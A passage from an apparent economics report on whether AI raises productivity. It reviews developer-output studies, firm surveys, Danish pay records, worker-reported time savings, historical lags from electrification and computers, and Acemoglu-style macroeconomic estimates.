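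Demirer and colleagues traced output through to published software. They combined public records from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used its tools. The data covered more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

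The data cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer, from 2025, brought the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages of production, with 50% more projects and 30% more releases (packaged versions ready for use). The next table gives the separate effects of the first two generations about five to seven months after adoption.

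| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that still needs people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. If AI uses more lines to do the same task, that could explain the huge rise in lines of code, but not why releases grew less than pull requests.

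Developers may adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Both are far below the 109% for agents. The effect on releases is much less certain than the effect on code, because the 20% rise in releases is no larger than the 23% rise in commits after Docker, and it varies by agent. Users of Claude Code made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

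The percentages are also averages of each person's percentage change. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 150. Since less active developers had larger percentage gains, total output rose by less than the averages suggest.

Demirer and colleagues then used data up to May 2026 to examine whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor, or people need longer to discover them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves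 or sell to other businesses, which is where a paid programmer's extra output would often go.

### Gains at the level of the firm

Firms' accounts include everything that happens after a task is finished. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs and other executives. Their answers about AI's effect on revenue imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026.

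The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by considerably more than the revenue figures imply. The difference could be due to delay, because most of the gains came from new products and better ways of reaching customers, which take time to increase revenue. It could also be due to wishful thinking, and the survey data aren't enough to tell which. In *Firm Data on AI*, the four-country survey, most executives reported no effect.

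Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can overstate AI's effect, because well-run, productive firms tend to adopt new technology first and would be ahead even if AI did nothing. Suppose AI users produce $110 an hour and other firms produce $100. If the users already produced $108 before they adopted AI, it can account for only about 2% of extra output, and the other $8 of the gap reflects differences between the firms that existed before adoption.

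This selection bias appears to be large. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) cites research by Calvino and Fontanelli on French firms, which found that the higher productivity of AI users was largely present before they adopted AI, except at firms that developed their own. A related problem affects forecasts. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) points out that early adopters may be the firms with the most to gain, in which case applying their results to other firms would overstate the total gain.

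In a 2026 study of more than 12,000 European firms, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs, and that medium-sized and large firms gained most. They tried to remove selection bias by using the adoption rates of comparable American firms, rather than each European firm's own decision to adopt, to predict which European firms were most exposed to AI. They then tested whether the exposed firms became more productive.

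The method works only if high adoption among American firms of a given type is unrelated to anything else that makes similar European firms productive. Strong demand for digital services on both continents, for example, would violate that condition. The 4% gain also applies only to firms that adopt AI, so if those firms accounted for 30% of output, the direct gain for the economy would be about 1.2%. The data largely predate the spread of AI agents, so the estimate is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

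Large American companies show no clear productivity gain from AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how deeply each company in the S&P 500 share index had adopted AI, based on its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Companies with deep adoption had higher profit margins but no higher or lower revenue per employee. Only 11% of companies had reached the deepest level by 2025, and revenue per employee differs so much between, say, an oil company and a supermarket chain that a gain of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed.

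Random assignment avoids the selection problem, but few researchers have been able to use it on whole businesses. In an experiment that began in 2023, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4 and gave the rest a standard business guide. Imas reports that after five months the adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while weak ones did 8% to 10% worse. The adviser could only make suggestions, so the result may not apply to agents that do the work themselves, but it is a reason not to assume that access to AI raises a firm's output.

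### Working hours and pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and the tools were the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Where employers provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. If 19% of a workforce really saved one hour of an eight-hour day, that would free about 2.4% of its total hours.

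In the records, the effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 2%. Employment and total pay also changed no differently at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at other firms.

These results measure workers' pay and time, not output. A firm could produce more with the same staff on the same pay and keep the difference as profit, or pass it on through lower prices. According to the records, people did not work fewer hours. The time they saved went into other work, better work or a slower pace. About 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks, including checking what the AI had produced.

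### From time saved to a gain for the whole economy

Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, have used workers' own reports to estimate the gain for the entire US economy. They ask people who used generative AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it. In November 2024 users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Roughly a quarter of workers were users, so the saving across all workers was:

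0.26 × 5.4% ≈ 1.4% of all hours

The economists then put this saving into a standard model of production, in which labour is one input among several, and estimated that labour productivity had risen by 1.1%. When they repeated the calculation with data from August 2025, the time saved had grown to 1.6% of all hours and the implied productivity gain to 1.3%. These are total gains since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the 1.3% gain, spread over almost three years, is a little under half a percentage point a year.

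The calculation assumes that workers know how much time they save, but they may not. In METR's first experiment, 16 programmers working on difficult projects reported that AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down, an error of about 40 percentage points. This is weak evidence about how accurately office workers estimate the time they save by using a chatbot for emails, but hardly any other studies have measured both reported and actual savings for the same people.

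People can also judge the time correctly and still overstate the benefit. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days and report saving two days, even though the project hardly needed a dashboard.

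Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the earlier experiment well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Surveys can also understate the gains. A worker may not notice the AI inside ordinary office software, and a question about time does not measure improvements in quality, such as the extra cancers that the Swedish radiologists found.

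The other main assumption is that people use the time they save to produce more. The Danish records suggest that they do not use it to work fewer hours, so productivity can rise only through extra output. Some of the saved time does lead to more output, as at He and colleagues' software company, but some of that output then waits for review or finds no users. If workers really saved half the time they report, and half of that time went into output that somebody paid for, the gain of 1.3% would shrink to about 0.3%:

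1.3% × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3%

Nobody has measured either of those halves for the workforce as a whole. The Danish study can't confirm or rule out a gain of 1.3%, because even if workers received all of it as pay, it would fall within the study's 2% limit.

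## Why do new technologies take years to raise productivity, and will AI be faster?

American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. Computers followed a similar pattern later in the century. The economic historian Paul David attributed both delays to the time firms needed to reorganise their work, an argument he restated in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). If AI follows the same pattern, the small gains that most firms report today are a poor guide to its eventual effect.

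### How factories electrified

Most nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. The engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if workers had to carry materials back and forth as a result.

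Factory owners at first kept the shafts and replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. In a textile mill, one motor could drive more than a thousand looms. From the late 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. In the final arrangement, called unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so cheaper power could not have raised productivity much. The larger gains came from the layout that unit drive allowed. Manufacturers could place machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials, a job that accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and alter one department without stopping the others. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more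 presses into the same building after it electrified.

Factories took a long time to switch to electric motors. In 1889 these motors supplied less than half of one per cent of factory power, according to horsepower totals in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Share of factory horsepower from electric motors | Share of that electric power bought from utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
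| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. David and Wright think most of the delay arose because it did not pay to scrap working factories, even those designed for steam or water power. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new ones.

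The real price of electricity from utilities also fell substantially after 1914–17. Around the same time, the end of mass immigration from Europe helped push real industrial wages 50% to 70% above their level of a decade earlier, which made saving labour more worthwhile. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) notes that growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's manufacturing TFP growth to electrification.

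Damron used records of 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 to measure how electrification affected productivity. It raised a mill's output per worker by 10% and its total factor productivity (TFP) by 9%, relative to mills that did not electrify. Extra machines and power per worker explain little of the gain, which suggests that better organisation explains much of it. Fully electrified mills were also much more productive than mills that kept some steam or water power, although the best-run mills may have been the most likely to electrify fully.

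The delay itself is disputed. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near hydroelectric plants and farther away. Near the plants, the energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, their productivity relative to the other industries had grown about 10% more than in places without cheap hydropower. Factories there changed their equipment and mix of workers within about ten years. The familiar long lag appeared only when the researchers ignored location and compared industries across the whole country.

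This evidence suggests that many manufacturers waited because electricity was still expensive or unavailable locally, and that those with cheap power reorganised fairly quickly. Damron's results partly support this, since factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. Access to AI depends less on location, because a firm in a remote town can buy the same model over the internet at the same price as a firm in San Francisco.

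### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. US output per hour rose by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972. Economists offered three explanations: statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains needed more time, which was the explanation Paul David favoured.

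Oliner and Sichel argued in 1994 that there was no puzzle, because computers were still a small part of the capital stock. Sichel's later estimates show the arithmetic. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software about 0.7%, while the stocks of each grew by 17% and 15% a year. Their combined contribution to annual growth was therefore:

0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points

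David accepted this point but replied that it did not explain why TFP growth had almost stopped. He also thought firms were using computers much as early factories had used motors. Many companies used their new personal computers as terminals for an old mainframe, the large central machine that ran their essential software. Writing a letter on a computer brought new chores, such as choosing formats and backing up files, which could take up the time the computer saved.

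Productivity growth picked up in about 1995 and averaged nearly 3% a year until 2004, according to *Understanding AI and productivity* by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. A table from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001) shows Oliner and Sichel's estimates of why annual growth was 1.04 percentage points higher in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. They estimated that 0.45 points came from firms using more information technology (IT), 0.37 from greater efficiency in making it, and 0.30 from greater efficiency in the rest of the economy. Other factors subtracted 0.10.

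Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) also traced much of the gain in TFP to the industries that produce computers and semiconductors. Those figures don't fit David's account well. Reorganising work around computers should mainly raise efficiency in the industries that use them, so in the late 1990s it could explain at most about 0.3 points of the acceleration. Deregulation, global trade and stable energy prices may also have contributed to those 0.3 points.

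Direct evidence also shows that firms were redesigning their work. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, joined it in the mid-1990s, when its economists were visiting factories to look for effects of computers. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Daly recalls that managers were rethinking factory design and business processes around computers. Lorry companies, for instance, used satellite positioning to cut trips with empty trailers. Official figures at the time did not show faster productivity growth, but later revisions put its start before 1995.

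IT contributed less to productivity growth after 2000. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) attributes much of the later growth to industry restructuring and to cost cutting by firms under pressure to restore profits. Some of that restructuring may have depended on computers, but growth accounting cannot show whether it did. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that productivity would grow by about 2.5% a year over the following decade. Growth averaged only about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so the computer boom faded after roughly ten years.

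### What slows firms down

Firms that adopt AI face similar obstacles. The main one in David's account is the need to redesign work. Several financial firms use AI to review the documents when a loan application arrives and to check the application at the end. If the application still waits three days for a loan officer in between, the customer gets the money hardly any sooner. Daly compares using AI this way to installing an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

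Redesigning how a firm works costs far more than the software. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that firms spend $9 or $10 on intangible investments, such as new processes and staff training, for every $1 they spend on the technology itself (reported in Wells, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, 2026). A small firm might be able to afford a chatbot subscription but be unable to spare its best people for months to rebuild its billing process.

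Even brief training helps. In the 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who received a short overview of how to use GPT-4 did better than those who received only the tool, according to Rinehart's written testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026). It is harder to teach people when to distrust an answer, which depends on the job.

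A model also needs access to the firm's data and software. To settle a claim, an insurer's AI agent has to read the policy, look up the customer's history and send an instruction to the payment system. These steps may involve three separate programs, installed in different decades, each with its own rules about who can view or change data. Companies had the same problem in 1990, when their essential data sat on mainframes and new desktop computers could do little more than display it.

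Checking unreliable output takes time as well. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it in 5 minutes, an expert checks it in 20, and one draft in five is so poor that the expert has to start again. The average time is:

5 + 20 + (0.2 × 60) = 37 minutes

That is a 38% saving. If checking takes 45 minutes instead of 20, the average rises to 62 minutes and the saving disappears. Better tools can shorten the checking. Rinehart notes that in a trial with 137 law students, a system that based its answers on legal sources cited fewer non-existent cases. Both this system and a reasoning model without that feature raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six types of task.

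A firm usually remains responsible when its AI makes a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Banks and hospitals have more to lose, and often must satisfy a regulator before letting software make decisions. Rules can also speed up adoption. US electrification accelerated partly because legal changes freed utilities from control by individual towns and let them build regional networks.

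Firms also often wait to replace systems that still work. Damron found that mills with water power were less likely to electrify than mills with steam, probably because their owners had invested more in a system that still worked. A hospital that bought a new records system last year may likewise wait until the contract ends before buying one designed for AI agents, even if the new one is clearly better.

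Finally, firms have to experiment to learn what the technology is good for, and some experiments fail. With AI, what they learn can go out of date. A company that spent 2024 building a process around a chatbot that drafts text may have to start again now that agents can do the whole job. Daly suggests that firms may be so busy learning new tools that they have not begun to rethink their business.

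The technology may also need adapting. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt because the early models suited only a narrow range of work. AI has likewise spread furthest in software and finance, where most of the work is already done on a computer.

Many firms that do not use AI say they see no use for it, so the costs of training and integration hardly matter to them yet. In the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason these firms gave was that AI did not apply to their business. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, firms most often reported difficulty finding a use for AI, ahead of its cost and a lack of skills. Both surveys predate AI agents. A roofing company that sees no use for AI may be right, or its owner may not know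 that AI can prepare quotes and chase unpaid bills.

### The argument for a slow path

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, adopting those products, and changing organisations and laws so that people can benefit from them. Better models speed up the early steps, but people and institutions limit the speed of the later ones.

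They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that many US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to demand long trials. The argument would apply even to a model that could do every task in a hospital, because doctors, insurers and courts would still have to learn to trust it.

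There is also a mathematical reason to expect the largest effect late. David showed that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after it has spread to more than half of its potential uses. Suppose the new method costs 30% less than the old one, and *d* is the share of output that firms make with it. Average cost is then 1 − 0.3*d*, and the contribution to productivity growth is:

TFP growth = 0.3 × (yearly rise in *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.3*d*)

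New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, with adoption (*d*) rising fastest at 50%. Because average cost keeps falling after that point, TFP growth peaks a little later, at about 54% in this example. Electrification of US factories passed 50% in about 1919, just as their productivity began to grow rapidly.

AI is far from that point if about a quarter of firms use it and workers spend about 2% of their hours using it. But the formula assumes the saving stays the same. AI tools improve every few months, which can raise productivity even at firms that already use them. David himself warned against predicting the course of one technology from that of another.

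### The argument for a fast path

AI avoids several of the costs that held back electricity and computers. It runs on phones and laptops that people already own, anyone can try a chatbot for free, and firms don't have to tear down factories to use it. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that manufacturers reorganised quickly once they had cheap power, cheap access to AI should shorten the delay considerably.

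However, the coding-agent bills at the software company that He and colleagues studied show that serious use is more expensive. Firms with old data systems also face much larger integration costs than a subscription price suggests.

Unlike the electric motor, AI may be able to reduce those costs itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects two old databases, turn a company's scattered instructions into a manual, and test a new process on past cases. Agents already do a good deal of programming. They are less help with changes that depend on authority. An agent can propose that a bank merge two departments, but someone with authority still has to settle the argument between the two managers.

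New firms could avoid reorganisation altogether. Damron found smaller gains from electrification among established factories than in comparisons that included new ones, and attributed the difference to the difficulty of redesigning an existing plant. A new accounting firm could start with AI agents doing the bookkeeping and hire people only for judgement and client meetings. If such firms took over 2% of the economy's working hours each year, and produced 30% more per hour than the firms they displaced, they would add 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would be a large effect, but many new firms fail, and nobody has shown that those built around AI are close to 30% more productive.

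The two sides also count the delay from different dates. Daly notes that AI research began in the 1940s and 1950s, so the economy may already be well into a transition as long as the one to electricity. The transition is only four years old if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. About 14 years passed between IBM's first personal computer in 1981 and the acceleration in productivity growth in 1995. The same delay after ChatGPT would end in about 2036.

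### Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

People have started using AI faster than they started using personal computers or the internet. In the Real-Time Population Survey of August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 55% of people in the US reported using generative AI, according to Wells. Bick, Blandin and Deming put use of personal computers at about 20% three years after the first IBM model, and use of the internet at about 30% three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. But a computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, so anyone who bought one had probably decided to use it seriously. People can try a free chatbot with much less commitment, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

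The answer is less clear from measures of deeper use. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power from motors that drove machinery directly grew by about 26% a year. Computers' share of the services that firms get from all their equipment also grew by about 26% a year between 1979 and 1997.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of all working hours that it saves. Based on workers' reports, this share rose from 1.4% in November 2024 to 1.6% in August 2025, an annual growth rate of about 19%, which is a little slower than for motors or computers. Because both figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%, and hours saved are not directly comparable to a share of power or equipment. Still, through mid-2025, this measure shows no sign that AI was reshaping work faster than earlier technologies had.

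Use may have accelerated since then. Token use among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose fourfold in the nine months to March 2026, much faster than anything in the records for motors or computers. But agents generate far more text than chatbots for each finished job, so useful work will have grown by less.

### What would favour each side

Those who expect fast productivity gains from AI and those who expect slow ones both predict that a growing share of firms and people will use it, so a further rise in that share would not settle the question. If the share kept rising while the hours people work with AI levelled off, or if gains appeared only at firms that had spent years redesigning their work, that would suggest AI will take years to raise productivity. Large differences between industries with similar access to AI would also fit the slow view, especially if liability and regulation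 kept hospitals and banks far behind software companies.

If AI follows the fast path, the time between adopting it and producing more will shrink. Firms that first adopt agents in 2026 should then raise their output per hour within about a year, sooner than firms that adopted chatbots in 2023 did. The gain has to appear in what firms sell. A rise in merged code changes, like the one at Microsoft, would not be enough.

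Changes in market share would also indicate how quickly AI could raise productivity. If young firms with far fewer staff than usual took substantial business from established law or accounting firms, the need to reorganise old companies would no longer hold the economy back. If established firms instead kept their customers and bought the young firms, the pace of productivity growth would still depend on how quickly large organisations can change.

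## How large a gain for the whole economy should follow from faster tasks?

A tool that doubles the speed of one task less than doubles a worker's output, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Economists who apply similar reasoning to whole economies get results ranging from a gain of less than 1% over ten years to growth many times faster than any large country has sustained.

### The limit within one job

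Suppose a share *s* of a worker's time goes to tasks that AI speeds up *k* times, and everything else takes as long as it did. The time needed for the same output falls from 1 to:

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 2, the time falls to 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of its original level, so output per hour rises by about 18%. If AI did those tasks instantly, the time would fall to 0.7 and output per hour would rise by 43%, the most that speeding up those tasks can achieve. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope.

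Once a tool is fairly fast, the range of tasks it covers matters more than its speed. Doubling the speed of 60% of the work raises output per hour by 43%, the same gain as doing 30% of all the work instantly.

The remaining work is often review, approval or a physical task. A home-care nurse who spends a tenth of the day writing notes can get at most 11% more done with a tool that writes them. An architect may produce drawings in a day instead of a week, but the planning committee still meets once a month. Waiting for the committee takes few working hours, so it does not appear in the formula, but it limits how many buildings the firm can finish.

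AI can also add to the remaining work. If a person spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents and AI halves that time, the week's work should take 34 hours. If checking the drafts adds three hours, it takes 37, and the gain in output per hour falls from 18% to 8%. Review became a bottleneck in this way at the software company that He and colleagues studied. A firm can move people from drafting to reviewing, but they need the skill to review.

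### Adding up the savings across an economy

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that lets economists add up many small savings. In its simplest form:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

If document review accounts for 2% of GDP and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5%. Cheaper review will also lead law firms to order more of it and to move staff around, but those shifts add very little to the gain, because in a competitive economy an extra hour of work is already worth about as much in one job as in another. This calculation is an approximation that works best for small changes.

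The best-known estimate for AI comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, combined Hulten's theorem with four numbers from other research:

- Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could largely do, make up 20% of GDP.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
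- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average from trials of customer support and professional writing.
- Labour makes up about 53% of the total cost of the tasks.

Multiplying them gives the gain in TFP over the whole decade:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Over time firms would respond by investing more, which would raise labour productivity further. If capital grows in line with output and labour's share of national income is 0.6, the gain in output per hour is 0.66 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.1%.

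Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. For example, a customer's problem is either solved or not, so a model can learn from past successes. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on those, so he lowers the estimate to less than 0.55%. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) calls Acemoglu's estimate deliberately conservative and notes that gains stay small where checking AI's work is costly or ambiguous.

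The figure is a total for ten years, though readers often mistake it for an annual one. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an earlier draft that put the gain at 0.71%, stresses this point. Its author would find a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

### The same formula with other inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so several moderate changes can together produce a much larger result. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then all together, with labour's share of cost kept at 53%.

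| Change | Exposed share of GDP | Share worth automating | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Twice the exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Larger saving per task | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.2% |

The 40% exposure estimate comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses the same data as Acemoglu. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. Arnon's and Acemoglu's estimates differ mostly because of the middle category, tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu read that category's score of 0.5 as "50%" and left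 the category out. Arnon counted those tasks as 70% exposed, the midpoint of the range, and also gave more weight to the category above. Arnon's reading is closer to the original definitions, and using the original scores directly as weights gives 38%.

Exposure varies widely among occupations. Arnon puts it at 76% of tasks in office and administrative support, 68% in business and financial operations, 23% among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. Exposure is zero for 29% of jobs.

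Arnon kept Acemoglu's assumption that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks, so just under 10% of today's GDP is affected. That share rises to about 15% over two decades, as exposed industries grow faster than others and automation becomes profitable for more tasks. The labour saving starts at 25%, the average of seven studies, and grows to 40%. If labour makes up about 60% of costs, these later values imply a long-run gain of:

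0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.036, or 3.6%

Arnon's own projection is a gain of 3.7% by 2075. The projected gain arrives slowly because Arnon assumes AI spreads through workplaces roughly as computers, the internet and cloud services did. AI adds only about 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of tasks to automate. By 2035, TFP is 1.5% higher than it would be without AI.

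Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula in 2024, using their own reading of the research on each input. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth, with a median of 0.68, or roughly 7% over ten years. A gain of that size requires something like 60% of tasks to be exposed to AI, half of those to be worth automating, and the total cost of each automated task to fall by 23%. None of these values is absurd by itself, but all three have to hold within the decade.

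### Official projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, is close to the cautious end of the range of estimates. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth for AI between 2026 and 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Fortune (2026) reported that this makes output in 2036 1% higher than it would be without AI. The CBO expects GDP to grow by only 1.8% a year because a slow-growing workforce offsets much of the benefit.

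The Trump administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0% a year. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts that generative AI will begin a "new wave of profound economic transformation". AI accounts for only part of the gap between this forecast and the 1.8% forecast, since the two also differ on matters such as immigration.

Some economists outside government fall between the two. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that his own forecast would include a bigger boost from AI. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. He does not expect the 10% a year that some in Silicon Valley hope for, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), a report by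 the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Which inputs have newer models overtaken?

Most of the inputs describe AI as it was between 2022 and 2024. Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and agents that work for hours without help did not exist. Wells reports that in March 2026 Anthropic estimated its Claude model could do 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and might eventually do 94%. Arnon's exposure figure for those jobs is 63%. Anthropic has a product to sell and defines exposure differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an exposed share of 20% of GDP now looks too low for an economy with so much office work. Better language models change the figures for construction or cleaning much less.

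The estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating is even more out of date. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Many vision projects were unprofitable because each firm had to pay for a system built for its own task. A general-purpose model needs far less tailoring, and one subscription covers hundreds of tasks, though integration and heavy use still cost money. No study has measured the equivalent share for today's agents.

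The savings per task come from chatbots and from tools that suggested the next few lines of code. For software, newer evidence shows what happens to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools, including agents, raised developers' releases by 30%, which means about 23% less time per release. Arnon's starting inputs imply a far smaller saving for computer and mathematical jobs:

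0.63 × 0.23 × 0.25 ≈ 0.036, or 3.6% of labour

The comparison favours AI somewhat, because the 23% covers only people who adopted the tools and depends on an uncertain estimate for releases. Even half that figure would be three times what the formula implies for the long run.

Workers' reports point the same way. Acemoglu's first three inputs multiply to a saving of 1.2% of the national wage bill after ten years:

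0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 0.012

In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American workers reported that AI was saving 1.6% of all working hours. They may well have exaggerated, but even if the real saving was half that, AI had already delivered about two-thirds of the total estimated for the decade. Either workers greatly overstated the saving or the estimate's inputs are too low.

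The same reports imply a larger gain for 2025 than Arnon's figure. Reported time savings grew by about 0.2% of all hours in nine months. With labour at 60% of costs, that would add roughly 0.1 percentage points to TFP, ten times Arnon's 0.01. Annual TFP figures vary too much from year to year to show which is right. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board judge the effect on national productivity growth to be small so far, which is consistent with either number (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

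### What the formula leaves out

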